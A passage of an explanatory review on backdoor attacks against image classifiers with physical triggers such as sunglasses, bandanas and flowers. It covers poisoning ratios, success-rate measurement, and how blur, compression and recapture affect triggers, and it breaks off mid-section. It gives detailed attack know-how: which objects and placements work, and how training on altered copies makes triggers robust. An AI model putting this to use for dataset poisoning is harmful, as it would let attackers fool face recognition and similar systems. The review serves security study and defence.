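# Physical-world backdoor triggers for image classifiers: visible, semantic and sample-specific triggers that survive distortion

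## What is a backdoor trigger, and what changes when it must be a real object?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog, kinds of food or the faces of a company's staff. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker when a particular trigger is in the picture, whatever else the picture shows. The classifier works about as well as any other on pictures without the trigger. The trigger can be a single bright pixel in one corner or an object such as a pair of sunglasses.

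In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted the first backdoors of this kind, in networks that read handwritten digits. The networks' error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but when one pixel in the bottom right corner was bright, they gave the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9% of the time. The usual test on images held back from training could not reveal the backdoor, because none of those images had the bright pixel.

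Most later research also used triggers that software adds to an image file. A smaller body of work, which began with stickers and eyewear, uses objects that a person can wear or place in front of a camera.

### How altered training data plants a backdoor

A modern image classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the pixels of a picture and computes a probability for every class; the class with the highest probability is its answer. To set the weights, a developer collects training images and labels each one with its class. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the total loss over all the images. Nobody specifies which features the network should use to recognize a dog, for example, so it can learn to use anything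 in the pixels that lowers the loss.

Backdoor attacks work because a network can learn any feature that helps it predict the labels, even an irrelevant one. Suppose an attacker takes photographs of many breeds of dog, adds a red flower to each and labels them all "Maltese". The dogs have little in common, so the flower is the best available clue to the label, and the network can lower its training loss by associating the flower with "Maltese". The flower and the "Maltese" label come from *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

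Some notation makes this exact. The training set has *n* images. The attacker alters the images in a subset *P* and gives them the label of the target class *t*. The poisoning ratio is *r* = |*P*|/*n*, where |*P*| is the number of images in *P*. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an ordinary image with true label *y*, *x′* for an image with the trigger, and ℓ for the loss on one image. Training then minimises

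(sum of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the clean images) + (sum of ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *t*) over the poisoned images).

The developer runs an ordinary training job without knowing that the sum has two parts, and there is little sign of this in the training progress. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tracked the two parts separately in a face recognition model with a glasses trigger. The clean part fell much as it did in a model without a backdoor.

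Papers calculate the poisoning rate in slightly different ways. Wang and colleagues replace images, so 50 altered images in a set of 1,000 give a rate of 5%. Wenger and colleagues add *m* poisoned images to *n* clean ones and report *m*/(*n* + *m*), so adding 50 images to 1,000 clean ones gives 4.8%, and adding 250 gives 20% rather than 25%.

The flower example is dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images have wrong labels that a person can spot by looking. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily such images can be found. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss, 0.6% of the set, included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled.

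Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so the flower goes into real pictures of Malteses. This barely works on its own, because the network can recognise a Maltese without relying on the flower. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class passed 50% success even at 25% poisoning. They then made the altered images slightly harder to recognise, so that the trigger became the easier clue again. The gap with wrong-label attacks has since narrowed, but *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still described clean-label attacks as needing more poisoned images for less success. The object-trigger studies by Wenger and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both used wrong labels, and their success rates depend on that choice.

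### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model lists the powers that a study assumes the attacker has. In most work on object triggers, the attacker can alter some of the training data and later arrange the scene in front of the camera. The developer chooses the network and its settings and runs the training. Gu and colleagues had assumed a much stronger attacker, an outside contractor who trains the whole model and can do anything to it as long as it passes the customer's accuracy check.

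Even the weaker attacker has to control both the training data and the test data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature with this requirement. A defender can therefore intervene either during training or at test time.

Outsiders have been able to alter very large training sets cheaply. Such sets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses belong to domains that have expired and are for sale. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two huge sets of captioned images. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks against such tampering.

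That result does not fully apply to object triggers. An attacker who buys a domain can swap the pictures but not the captions, so they cannot simply mislabel images. Object triggers also require a much larger share of poisoned images. Wang and colleagues poisoned at least 5% of the training images to make a real flower work as a trigger, and Wenger and colleagues put the requirement for faces at 15% to 25%. Shares of that size are more plausible in a small, specialised dataset, where one contractor or crowdworker might supply many of the pictures. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. The cases they list were attacks on a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from data sent by strangers.

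People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a normally trained model misclassify them. Both kinds of attack have used stickers on stop signs. An adversarial example needs no poisoned training because it exploits a weakness the model already has, but the attacker must find a sticker design that works on that weakness. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness, and so can choose the sticker first, including one that looks innocent. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to treat particular features of a picture specially.

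### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds a flower to 50 of 1,000 training images of dogs and relabels those 50 as Maltese, so the poisoning rate *r* is 5%. After training, a researcher who knows the trigger runs two tests.

The first test uses 200 ordinary images. The classifier gets 180 right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A model without the backdoor might have got 182, and a developer would put the difference down to chance. The second test uses 100 images that contain the flower, none of a Maltese. The classifier answers "Maltese" for 90, gives the right breed for 6 and another wrong breed for 4. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of trigger images classified as the target class, is 90%. The robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly, is 6%. In a test like this, these two rates can't add up to more than 100%.

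The second test needed to leave out Malteses because labelling a Maltese "Maltese" doesn't show that the attack worked. Turner and colleagues therefore define ASR over images from other classes only. Others include the target class. Wenger and colleagues, for example, ran their attack with each of ten people in turn as the target and averaged the results. Their models without any backdoor scored an "attack success" of about 10%, because every photograph gets one of ten names and so the average over all ten targets has to be a tenth. A score of 10% on this measure therefore means the attack had no effect.

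A high ASR also means little if the model's clean accuracy is low, because a developer would probably discard the model before anyone could use the backdoor. In tests by Wang and colleagues on dog breeds, an attack called WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, reached an ASR of 99.6%, but its clean accuracy was 66.5%. Most of the other attacks kept clean accuracy between 85% and 90%.

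### From an edited file to an object in front of a camera

A digital trigger is a pattern that software adds to an image file. To use one against a working system, the attacker must edit the file between the camera and the classifier. This is easy when a website accepts uploaded pictures but hard with a door camera or a car. Wenger and colleagues call this access a "rather strong assumption". *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoors in object detectors, reports that digital triggers are less effective in real-world applications because they require image editing.

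A physical trigger removes that need. The attacker puts on a scarf or sets a flower next to the dog, and the camera records the trigger. "Physical" here describes the trigger at the moment of use; the training images may still be made with editing software, and in much of the recent work they are.

Many digital triggers have no physical version. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) gives two examples, a small white square and faint noise spread over the whole image, and calls both practically impossible to create in a real setting. Sunglasses and hats are easy to use as physical triggers and attract little attention.

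A digital trigger can have the same pixels in the same place in every file, but a real object never looks exactly the same in two photos. Its position and apparent shape change with the camera's distance and angle, which is why standard attacks are weak in physical use, according to *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020). A follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), found that even slight changes in a trigger's location or appearance could cut the success rate sharply. The lighting also changes, and the sensor loses detail. Blur from poor focus or a moving hand, noise from a dim room, and compression for storage or sending degrade the image further. A more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that real-world triggers can be highly effective under many conditions, but still lists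 placement, viewpoint and image quality as their weak points.

Researchers test backdoor triggers in three settings, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. In a digital test, software adds the trigger to the test images, which go straight to the classifier. In a recapture test, someone prints those altered images and photographs the prints. In a real-object test, someone photographs scenes that contain the actual object. Wang and colleagues call the last two "digital-to-physical" and "physical". A recapture test uses a real camera, but the trigger is still a flat picture of the flower that the software drew. Only the real-object test shows whether a different flower, with depth and its own shadows, will also activate the backdoor.

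ASR can be much lower with real objects than in digital tests. With the red flower, 5% poisoning and a standard network called ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.7% in the digital test, 97.6% in the recapture test and 65% with real flowers. The small rise from the digital test to the recapture test is almost certainly noise, because all their recapture figures for dogs are multiples of 1/42, which suggests a sample of about 42 pictures. The real-flower figure is based on 100 photographs and could be off by about nine points either way, which is far too little to account for the gap.

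### Effectiveness, stealth and robustness

Wang and colleagues name three goals for the attacker. Effectiveness means a high attack success rate (ASR). Stealth means that a person who inspects the poisoned images notices nothing odd. Robustness means that the backdoor still works after distortion by cameras and image processing.

Each goal is fairly easy to reach if the attacker gives up on the others. A large, bright trigger survives blur and compression but is easy to see, while a faint one is hard to see but tends to vanish when the image is compressed. Poisoning more images raises the success rate but leaves more altered images to find, and Vassilev and colleagues report that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it. Poisoned images with correct labels pass inspection, but they weaken the attack. Wang and colleagues try to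 avoid these tradeoffs by using an object that is plainly visible but looks as if it belongs in the scene. They call their trigger VSSC, for visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible.

Their definition of stealth covers only the human eye. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured the traces that attacks leave in several places, including a network's internal features and its weights, across four datasets and three types of network. Attacks that left faint traces in one place often left strong traces in another, and few left only faint traces everywhere. A defender who examines the network may therefore detect a flower trigger that no human inspector would question.

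## Can everyday objects activate a backdoor?

*BadNets*, the first backdoor paper, showed that a real object can work as a trigger. Gu and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs of US road signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They digitally added a small yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower to some of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. In the digital test, the networks classified 90% to 94% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

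The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which is the probability it computed for that one photograph, not a success rate. The test showed that a backdoor planted by pasting pictures onto training images can respond to a real piece of paper, but it didn't measure how often this would happen from another angle or in worse light.

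Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested whether real glasses could trigger a backdoor in a face recognition network. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. They tested one friend at a time and kept that friend's face out of the training data. The poisoned training images were the 20 photographs of the other four friends in the same glasses, plus up to 180 images edited to lay a picture of the glasses over a stranger's face.

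With the sunglasses, two of the friends reached an ASR of 100% after only 40 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000. The other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were harder to use, and Chen and colleagues report only that every friend reached at least 20%, or one of their five test photographs, after 80 poisoned images. That could still be enough for an attacker who can try several poses in front of a door camera.

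### Seven objects tested on ten people

Wenger and colleagues tested physical triggers on a larger scale. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, without a trigger and with seven cheap objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (an outline and a filled-in design), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. This gave them 3,205 photographs, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one.

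They then trained networks of three standard designs (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet) to recognise the ten people. The table gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy when 25% of the training images were poisoned, both averaged over the ten possible targets.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
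| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |
| No backdoor | 10% / 100% | 10% / 99% | 10% / 100% |

Six of the seven objects worked well on all three networks. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is fair for VGG16 but understates the effect on ResNet50 and DenseNet, where the dots and tattoos lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. A developer who expected near-perfect accuracy on ten faces might well notice the drop.

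The researchers also varied the poisoning ratio on VGG16. For the six successful objects, the ASR rose quickly and levelled off at 98% or more, while clean accuracy stayed nearly perfect. For the earrings, the ASR rose slowly and reached only 80% when 40% of the training images were poisoned. By then, clean accuracy had fallen to 75%.

### Why the earrings failed

A trigger's size, location or content could explain the difference. Size is an unlikely cause, because the tattoos were about as small as the earrings but worked far better.

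Wenger and colleagues examined the role of trigger location using class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a network's classification. For the network with the earring backdoor, the maps highlighted areas on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. Earrings hang at the edge of the face, where changes to the picture have little effect on the classification.

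The researchers then used editing software to place the earring at various distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three new networks for each position. The ASR fell as the earring moved outwards. On VGG16, it was 99% with an earring in the middle of the face and 69% with the earrings in their usual place. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck cut their ASR from 99% to 81%, and the same move cut the bandana's from 98% to 72%. The trigger was in the same place in the training and test images each time, so a mismatch in position can't explain the drop.

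DenseNet's ASR, however, stayed high with off-face triggers: 86% for earrings, 95% for the bandana and 100% for sunglasses. But its clean accuracy fell to 63%, 64% and 82%. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network can't easily use the trigger, it links other features of the poisoned photographs, such as details of the faces, to the target person, and so labels ordinary photographs as the target too. This may also explain part of the high ASR, since such a network would sometimes label people wearing the trigger as the target even if it ignored the trigger. Overall, off-face triggers tended either to work less well or to greatly reduce the model's clean accuracy.

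A trigger's size can still matter when its location is the same. In Chen and colleagues' digital tests, which blended glasses faintly into the images, thin black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as purple sunglasses to succeed as often. They suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they changed a larger area around the eyes, although the two pairs also differed in colour.

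A larger object isn't always better. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) studied a different attack, which hides faint noise in correctly labelled pictures of the target person. It tested seven accessories on two pairs of people, where one person in each pair tried to pass as the other. Earrings were weak again, at 11% and 2%, but a headband was weaker still, at 8% and 0%. The results also depended on the people involved. A face mask worked better than a fake beard in one pair (94% against 71%) and worse in the other (59% against 98%). A trigger has an advantage if it covers the features by which the network recognises the wearer, or if it resembles something the target often wears.

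The earrings' appearance had little to do with their failure, since they worked well in the middle of the face. Appearance matters more for accidental activation, because objects similar to the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. But the 26 accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

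The clean training data caused this result for the sunglasses. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had correctly labelled examples of faces with glasses. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new networks, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. Chen and colleagues had found that no other glasses activated their backdoor, perhaps because their much larger training set contained plenty of people in glasses.

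Accidental activations are a weakness of everyday triggers because they can expose the backdoor. For example, a developer may notice that a face recognition system keeps misidentifying an employee who wears a woolly hat. An attacker needs an object that is common enough to avoid suspicion but distinctive enough that other people don't activate the backdoor by accident.

### Poisoning only some of the classes

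The main experiments assume that the attacker can supply poisoned photographs of everyone the network has to recognise, but a dishonest crowdworker might reach only part of the data. Wenger and colleagues imitated this by combining their ten volunteers with 65 people from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. The attacker supplied images for 10 of the 75 classes and poisoned only a quarter of those images. The target was one of the public figures, whose photographs the attacker had not altered.

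VGG16 still learned the backdoor. The attack success rate was 100% for sunglasses, 99% and 97% for the two tattoos, 98% for the bandana and 85% for the dots. It dropped to 68% for white tape, and the researchers left the earrings out. In a separate test with up to 500 classes, the rate stayed above 95% for sunglasses and the bandana.

An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target's photographs or most of the dataset. But only the ten people whose photographs the attacker had supplied wore the triggers in these tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether one of the 65 public figures could put on the sunglasses and pass as the target.

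Wenger and colleagues also ran a small test outside face recognition. They took 120 ordinary pictures for each of nine classes, such as backpacks, coffee mugs and tennis balls, from the public ImageNet collection. They also stuck a yellow smiling emoji on similar objects nearby and took 40 photographs per class. With at least 10% poisoning, clean accuracy and ASR were both around 90% or higher.

The sticker test is weaker evidence than the face results. Its clean pictures came from ImageNet and its poisoned ones from the researchers' own surroundings, so the two sets differed in much more than the sticker. The network could have learned to associate the target class with those rooms or that camera. Photographs of the same objects in the same rooms without the sticker would have ruled this out. The face experiments had such a control, because the same volunteers appeared with and without the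 trigger. Wenger and colleagues call the sticker test limited and offer it only as initial evidence.

### Few people, small data and high poisoning ratios

The face study's test photographs showed the same ten people as its training photographs, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the test person out of training. High success on people seen in training doesn't guarantee that a stranger could use the trigger.

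Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, object that the volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance and the test photographs closely resembled the poisoned training photographs. They trained a network on 100 people with 0.5% poisoning and tested it under harder physical conditions. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 11%, but rose to 82% when they varied the poisoned images during training to imitate changes in angle, distance and lighting. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that use similar variation to tolerate changes in scale, rotation and light.

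The 82% result requires a stronger attacker who controls the training job, though, because Xue and colleagues applied fresh changes to the poisoned images in every round of training. Someone who only contributes photographs can vary them in advance but can't change them during training. The result below 11% is therefore closer to what a simple data-poisoning attack would achieve at that ratio in difficult conditions.

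Wenger and colleagues partly answered the complaint about similar photographs. They used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, extracted the faces from the video and measured an ASR of 95%. Their larger triggers also remained effective when they blurred or compressed the test images or added noise. These tests make it unlikely that the backdoor depended on a particular background or camera, but they don't show how well it would work at extreme angles or on new people.

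The training method also limits the findings. Wenger and colleagues used transfer learning, which adapts a network already trained on a larger dataset to a new task. For the main face experiments, they adjusted only the last two layers. This is common when data are scarce, but it leaves most of the network unchanged, so a developer who retrains every layer could get a different result.

The poisoning ratio of 25% is hard to interpret because the dataset was so small. The researchers trained on 428 clean photographs (80% of 535), so they needed only about 143 poisoned ones to reach that ratio. But they labeled all 143 as the target person, who had about 43 clean training photographs. About three quarters of the photographs with that label were therefore poisoned, and most of those showed somebody else, which a developer who looked through them would notice immediately.

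### Larger collections of photographs

Later work used more photographs and far lower poisoning ratios. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a 2026 conference paper by Dao, Doan and Wong, describes two collections. The first has 3,344 clean face photographs and 9,790 with a trigger, more than three times as many trigger photographs as Wenger and colleagues took. The triggers are sunglasses, a fake beard, a face mask, a hat, a headband, a sticker and earrings. The researchers added pictures of 90 public figures from PubFig, giving a total of 100 people and 12,675 clean images. Their 2024 paper describes 8,104 further photographs for measuring accidental activations.

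The second collection has 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book, and 330 of cats alone. The researchers added these to a public set of 45 other mammals, for a total of 46 species and 14,081 clean images. The cat photographs are useful because the object can appear anywhere in the picture and at many sizes, while sunglasses almost always sit in the same place on a face. They also show cats both with and without the objects, a control missing from the emoji test.

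Dao and colleagues mainly developed attacks that keep the labels correct, but for comparison they also tried simply mislabelling real photographs of the trigger. Thirty pictures of one person in sunglasses, 0.29% of the training set, gave an ASR above 99%. Object triggers therefore don't always need a high poisoning ratio. However, the attacker's goal was easier here, because the backdoor had to work for only one person, while Wenger and colleagues' had to work for all ten. The two attacks also differ less in the number of poisoned photographs, 30 against about 143, than in the poisoning ratio.

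The same method worked less well on cats, with similar numbers of poisoned pictures. When the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, a tennis ball made it mistake a cat for a koala 90% of the time, and a phone made it mistake a cat for a red panda 78% of the time. Those rates fell to 73% and 56% when they retrained the whole network. With sunglasses, retraining the whole network instead of the final layer made almost no difference. The near-perfect scores for face accessories may therefore be a poor guide to how well objects that can appear anywhere in a scene work as triggers, especially if the developer retrains every layer.

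The new collections do less to widen the range of people and animals. All the face triggers are again on ten volunteers. These are nine Asian men and one Asian woman, whereas Wenger and colleagues recruited six white, three Asian and one Black volunteer. In the animal collection, only the cats have triggers.

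## Why do faint triggers fail when an image is blurred, compressed or photographed again?

Distortion destroys fine detail first. Lenses, printers and image software average neighbouring pixels or discard small differences between them, and most faint triggers consist of such differences. A bandana or a flower stands out from its surroundings over a wide area, so more of it survives.

Some bright, clearly visible triggers also fail, so loss of detail is only part of the problem. These triggers remain in the image but no longer look enough like the version the network learned.

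### What blur removes

Any picture is mathematically a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. Short waves make up fine texture and long waves make up broad shapes. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using weights that follow a bell curve of width *s* pixels. This leaves every wave in place but lowers its contrast. A wave that repeats every *L* pixels has an angular frequency of *w* = 2π/*L*, and the blur multiplies its contrast by

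exp(−*s*²*w*²/2).

The finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so *L* is 2 and *w* is π. A light blur with *s* = 1 leaves it with exp(−π²/2), or about 0.7%, of its contrast, while a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 98%.

| Wave repeats every | Contrast left at *s* = 1 | Contrast left at *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | almost none |
| 4 pixels | 29% | almost none |
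| 8 pixels | 73% | 6% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 84% |

The formula treats the picture as continuous. On actual pixels, the finest pattern keeps about 1.4% of its contrast, but this makes little practical difference. If a trigger makes every other column of pixels 10 levels brighter on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the blur reduces the difference to about a seventh of a level. Image files normally store whole levels, so rounding removes most of what remains.

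*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) describes a tradeoff between hiding a trigger and making it survive filtering. Fine patterns are harder to notice but easy to filter out. An attacker can use a coarser pattern, which survives filtering but looks odd if it is strong.

*Checkerboard* (2026) measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a public collection of images 32 pixels wide. Its trigger was a faint checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3×3 square left an ASR of 89%, but a 5×5 square cut it to about 1%. With checkerboard squares two pixels wide, the ASR after 5×5 averaging was 73%. Plain 5×5 averaging reduces both checkerboards to a twenty-fifth of their original contrast, so lost contrast alone can't explain the difference. The network probably also responds more readily to the coarser pattern.

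### What compression removes

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block with 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. The software divides each coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people barely notice, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

Suppose a trigger adds 30 to two JPEG coefficients that were both zero, one for a coarse pattern with a step of 10 and one for a fine pattern with a step of 100. JPEG divides the coarse coefficient by its step to get 3, and decoding restores it to 30. The fine coefficient becomes 0.3, which rounds to zero, so that part of the trigger is lost. JPEG can erase a coefficient this way once it is smaller than half a step, whereas blur weakens a pattern gradually.

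Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested how compression affects attacks that had worked well on uncompressed images. They compressed all the images, clean and poisoned, before training, as someone who shares a large dataset might. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78% for WaNet, which warps the image, 44% for BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours, and 13% for FTrojan, which combines middle and high frequencies specifically to survive filtering (*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*). On a smaller network, MobileNetV2, all three were below 17%.

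These figures come from a compressor based on a neural network. The results on ResNet-18 were almost the same with JPEG 2000, a conventional format. Two clean-label attacks also did badly after compression, with ASRs of 10% and 17% on road signs.

Faint triggers don't have to fail, though. Li and colleagues also built one for compression that varies how much detail the compressor keeps in different parts of the picture. Its attack success rate was above 99% in their main tests, and people who inspected the images did about as well at spotting the poisoned ones as if they had guessed. However, the attacker has to control how the poisoned files are compressed, which is a stronger assumption than being able to supply photographs.

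A second round of JPEG compression at the default quality reduced the ASR to 96% for a coarse version of this trigger and 89% for a finer one. The coarse version was also easier to find. A simple detector trained on examples of each version reached 87% balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%) on the coarse one and 71% on the finer one.

A large visible trigger needs no special design to survive compression. *FIGhost* (2025) used fluorescent ink on traffic signs and compressed all the images as JPEGs before training. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at or above 96% on all four models tested.

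### Visible triggers that no longer match

Even a bright patch like the trigger in *BadNets* can fail after a small shift. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* tested a black and grey square, three pixels wide, in one corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. When the researchers moved the square by two or three pixels in the test images, less than a tenth of the picture's width, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. The ASR also fell sharply when they darkened the grey pixels, but brightening them made little difference.

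The square appeared in exactly one place and one shade during training, so training never rewarded the network for recognising any other version. A defender can exploit this without knowing the trigger. In the follow-up study, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, flipping each test image horizontally cut the ASR on a VGG-19 network from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Flipping had no effect on an attack with a symmetrical trigger, but shrinking the image by four pixels and padding the edges cut that attack's ASR from 96% to 4% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

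Small patches are also more vulnerable to blur than they look. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) found that they contain a lot of fine detail, because they have sharp edges and don't blend into the surrounding pixels.

### Training on altered copies

An attacker can overcome this by training the network on many versions of the trigger. In the same follow-up study, the researchers randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training. The patch then had an ASR of 100% with or without the flipping and shrinking defences. They also printed a few test pictures and photographed them from near and far. The strengthened backdoor worked on all of them, while the ordinary one failed, but there were too few pictures to give a reliable success rate.

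In their face study, Xue and colleagues gave each poisoned photograph a 50% chance of such a change in every round of training. They tested three triggers, each on 20 photographs for five target people.

| Trigger on the forehead | Easy conditions, ordinary training | Easy conditions, altered copies | Hard conditions, ordinary training | Hard conditions, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
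| Black triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

The ordinary backdoors worked well in easy conditions, so the network had learned the triggers, but not how they look from other angles and in other light. With 50 poisoned photographs, the ASR for the square in hard conditions was 15% after ordinary training and 90% after training with altered copies. After ordinary training, it stayed low even with 100 poisoned photographs.

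With altered copies, the square's ASR in hard conditions ranged from 65% to 90% depending on the target. In *PTB*, the 2022 journal version of the study, Xue, He and colleagues also used a second collection of faces. On those faces, the ASR in hard conditions was 13% to 21% with ordinary training and 78% to 86% with altered copies.

Xue and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training, but developers often distort the training images themselves. Data augmentation, a standard way to get more from a small dataset, randomly flips, crops or rotates the training images, including any poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues, for example, rotated their photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width, which may have made their backdoors more robust without extra work by the attacker.

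### Blur, compression and noise with visible objects

Wenger and colleagues distorted only the test photographs, so their networks could not learn from distorted images. They blurred the photographs by averaging squares of pixels, called kernels, up to 40 pixels wide. They also applied increasingly heavy JPEG compression and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 brightness levels.

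The bandana and the sunglasses, the two largest triggers tested, kept a high ASR even when distortion noticeably lowered clean accuracy. For some of the smaller triggers, ASR and clean accuracy fell together as the images got worse. A defender therefore can't count on blur or compression to disable a large trigger, because distortion strong enough to hide a bandana may also make the face hard for the network to recognise.

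Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on red flowers digitally inserted into dog pictures, with 10% of the training images poisoned. They also tested eight other attacks. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, and strong blur disabled some of the visible ones. The flower had the highest attack success rate overall.

Their distortions, with blur kernels up to 19 pixels wide and noise up to 28 levels, were milder than those in the face study. With common software defaults, a 19-pixel kernel corresponds to an *s* of about 3. By the formula above, this blur removes most of a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels but leaves most of one that repeats every 32. It should therefore erase a fine grid inside a patch but not a flower that covers much of a 224-pixel picture.

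Wang and colleagues also mapped which parts of the distorted images contributed most to the classification. The maps still highlighted the flower trigger, but for two attacks with visible patches, the highlighted area moved elsewhere.

### Printing and photographing the pictures

A recapture test combines all these problems. The printer and the lens both blur the picture, and resizing the photograph for the classifier averages its pixels again.

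Wang and colleagues printed their test images and photographed them with an iPhone 12 in natural light from 30 to 40 centimetres away. The images came from ImageNet-Dogs, which has 15 breeds, and FOOD-11, which has 11 kinds of food. The VSSC trigger was a red flower for the dogs and nuts for the food. The table shows results for ResNet-18 with 5% of the training images poisoned. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and Blended lays a faint cartoon picture over the whole image.

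| Attack | Dogs: digital ASR | Dogs: recapture ASR | Dogs: recapture clean accuracy | Food: digital ASR | Food: recapture ASR | Food: recapture clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.57% | 0% | 88.10% | 99.64% | 6.67% | 40.00% |
| SSBA | 99.43% | 0% | 80.95% | 96.12% | 6.67% | 63.33% |
| Blended | 97.29% | 26.19% | 83.33% | 93.48% | 33.33% | 63.33% |
| WaNet | 99.57% | 76.19% | 33.33% | 34.91% | 20.00% | 50.00% |
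| VSSC | 95.65% | 97.62% | 92.86% | 93.91% | 93.33% | 66.67% |

The BadNets and SSBA triggers almost stopped working, although the photographs were still readable. The BadNets network named the correct breed in 81% of the recaptured dog photographs that had the patch. The Blended trigger worked somewhat better, consistent with the blur calculation, because it is a cartoon picture with broad shapes as well as fine lines.

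WaNet's ASR of 76.19% on dogs is misleading. Its clean accuracy on recaptured pictures was only 33.33%, so the network was probably giving the target label to many pictures that had no trigger. The result was more extreme on food with 10% poisoning, where WaNet had an ASR of 96.67% and a clean accuracy of 3.33%.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* reports that some image generators leave fine traces in the pictures they make, so a network trained on generated flowers might learn those traces instead of the flower. Printing and photographing a picture should destroy most of these traces, yet VSSC's ASR stayed above 90%, so the network was probably responding to something larger.

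### How far to trust the recapture results

The recapture test probably used about 42 dog pictures and about 30 food pictures, since the food percentages are all multiples of 1/30. If so, 97.62% is 41 successes out of 42, and 93.33% is 28 out of 30.

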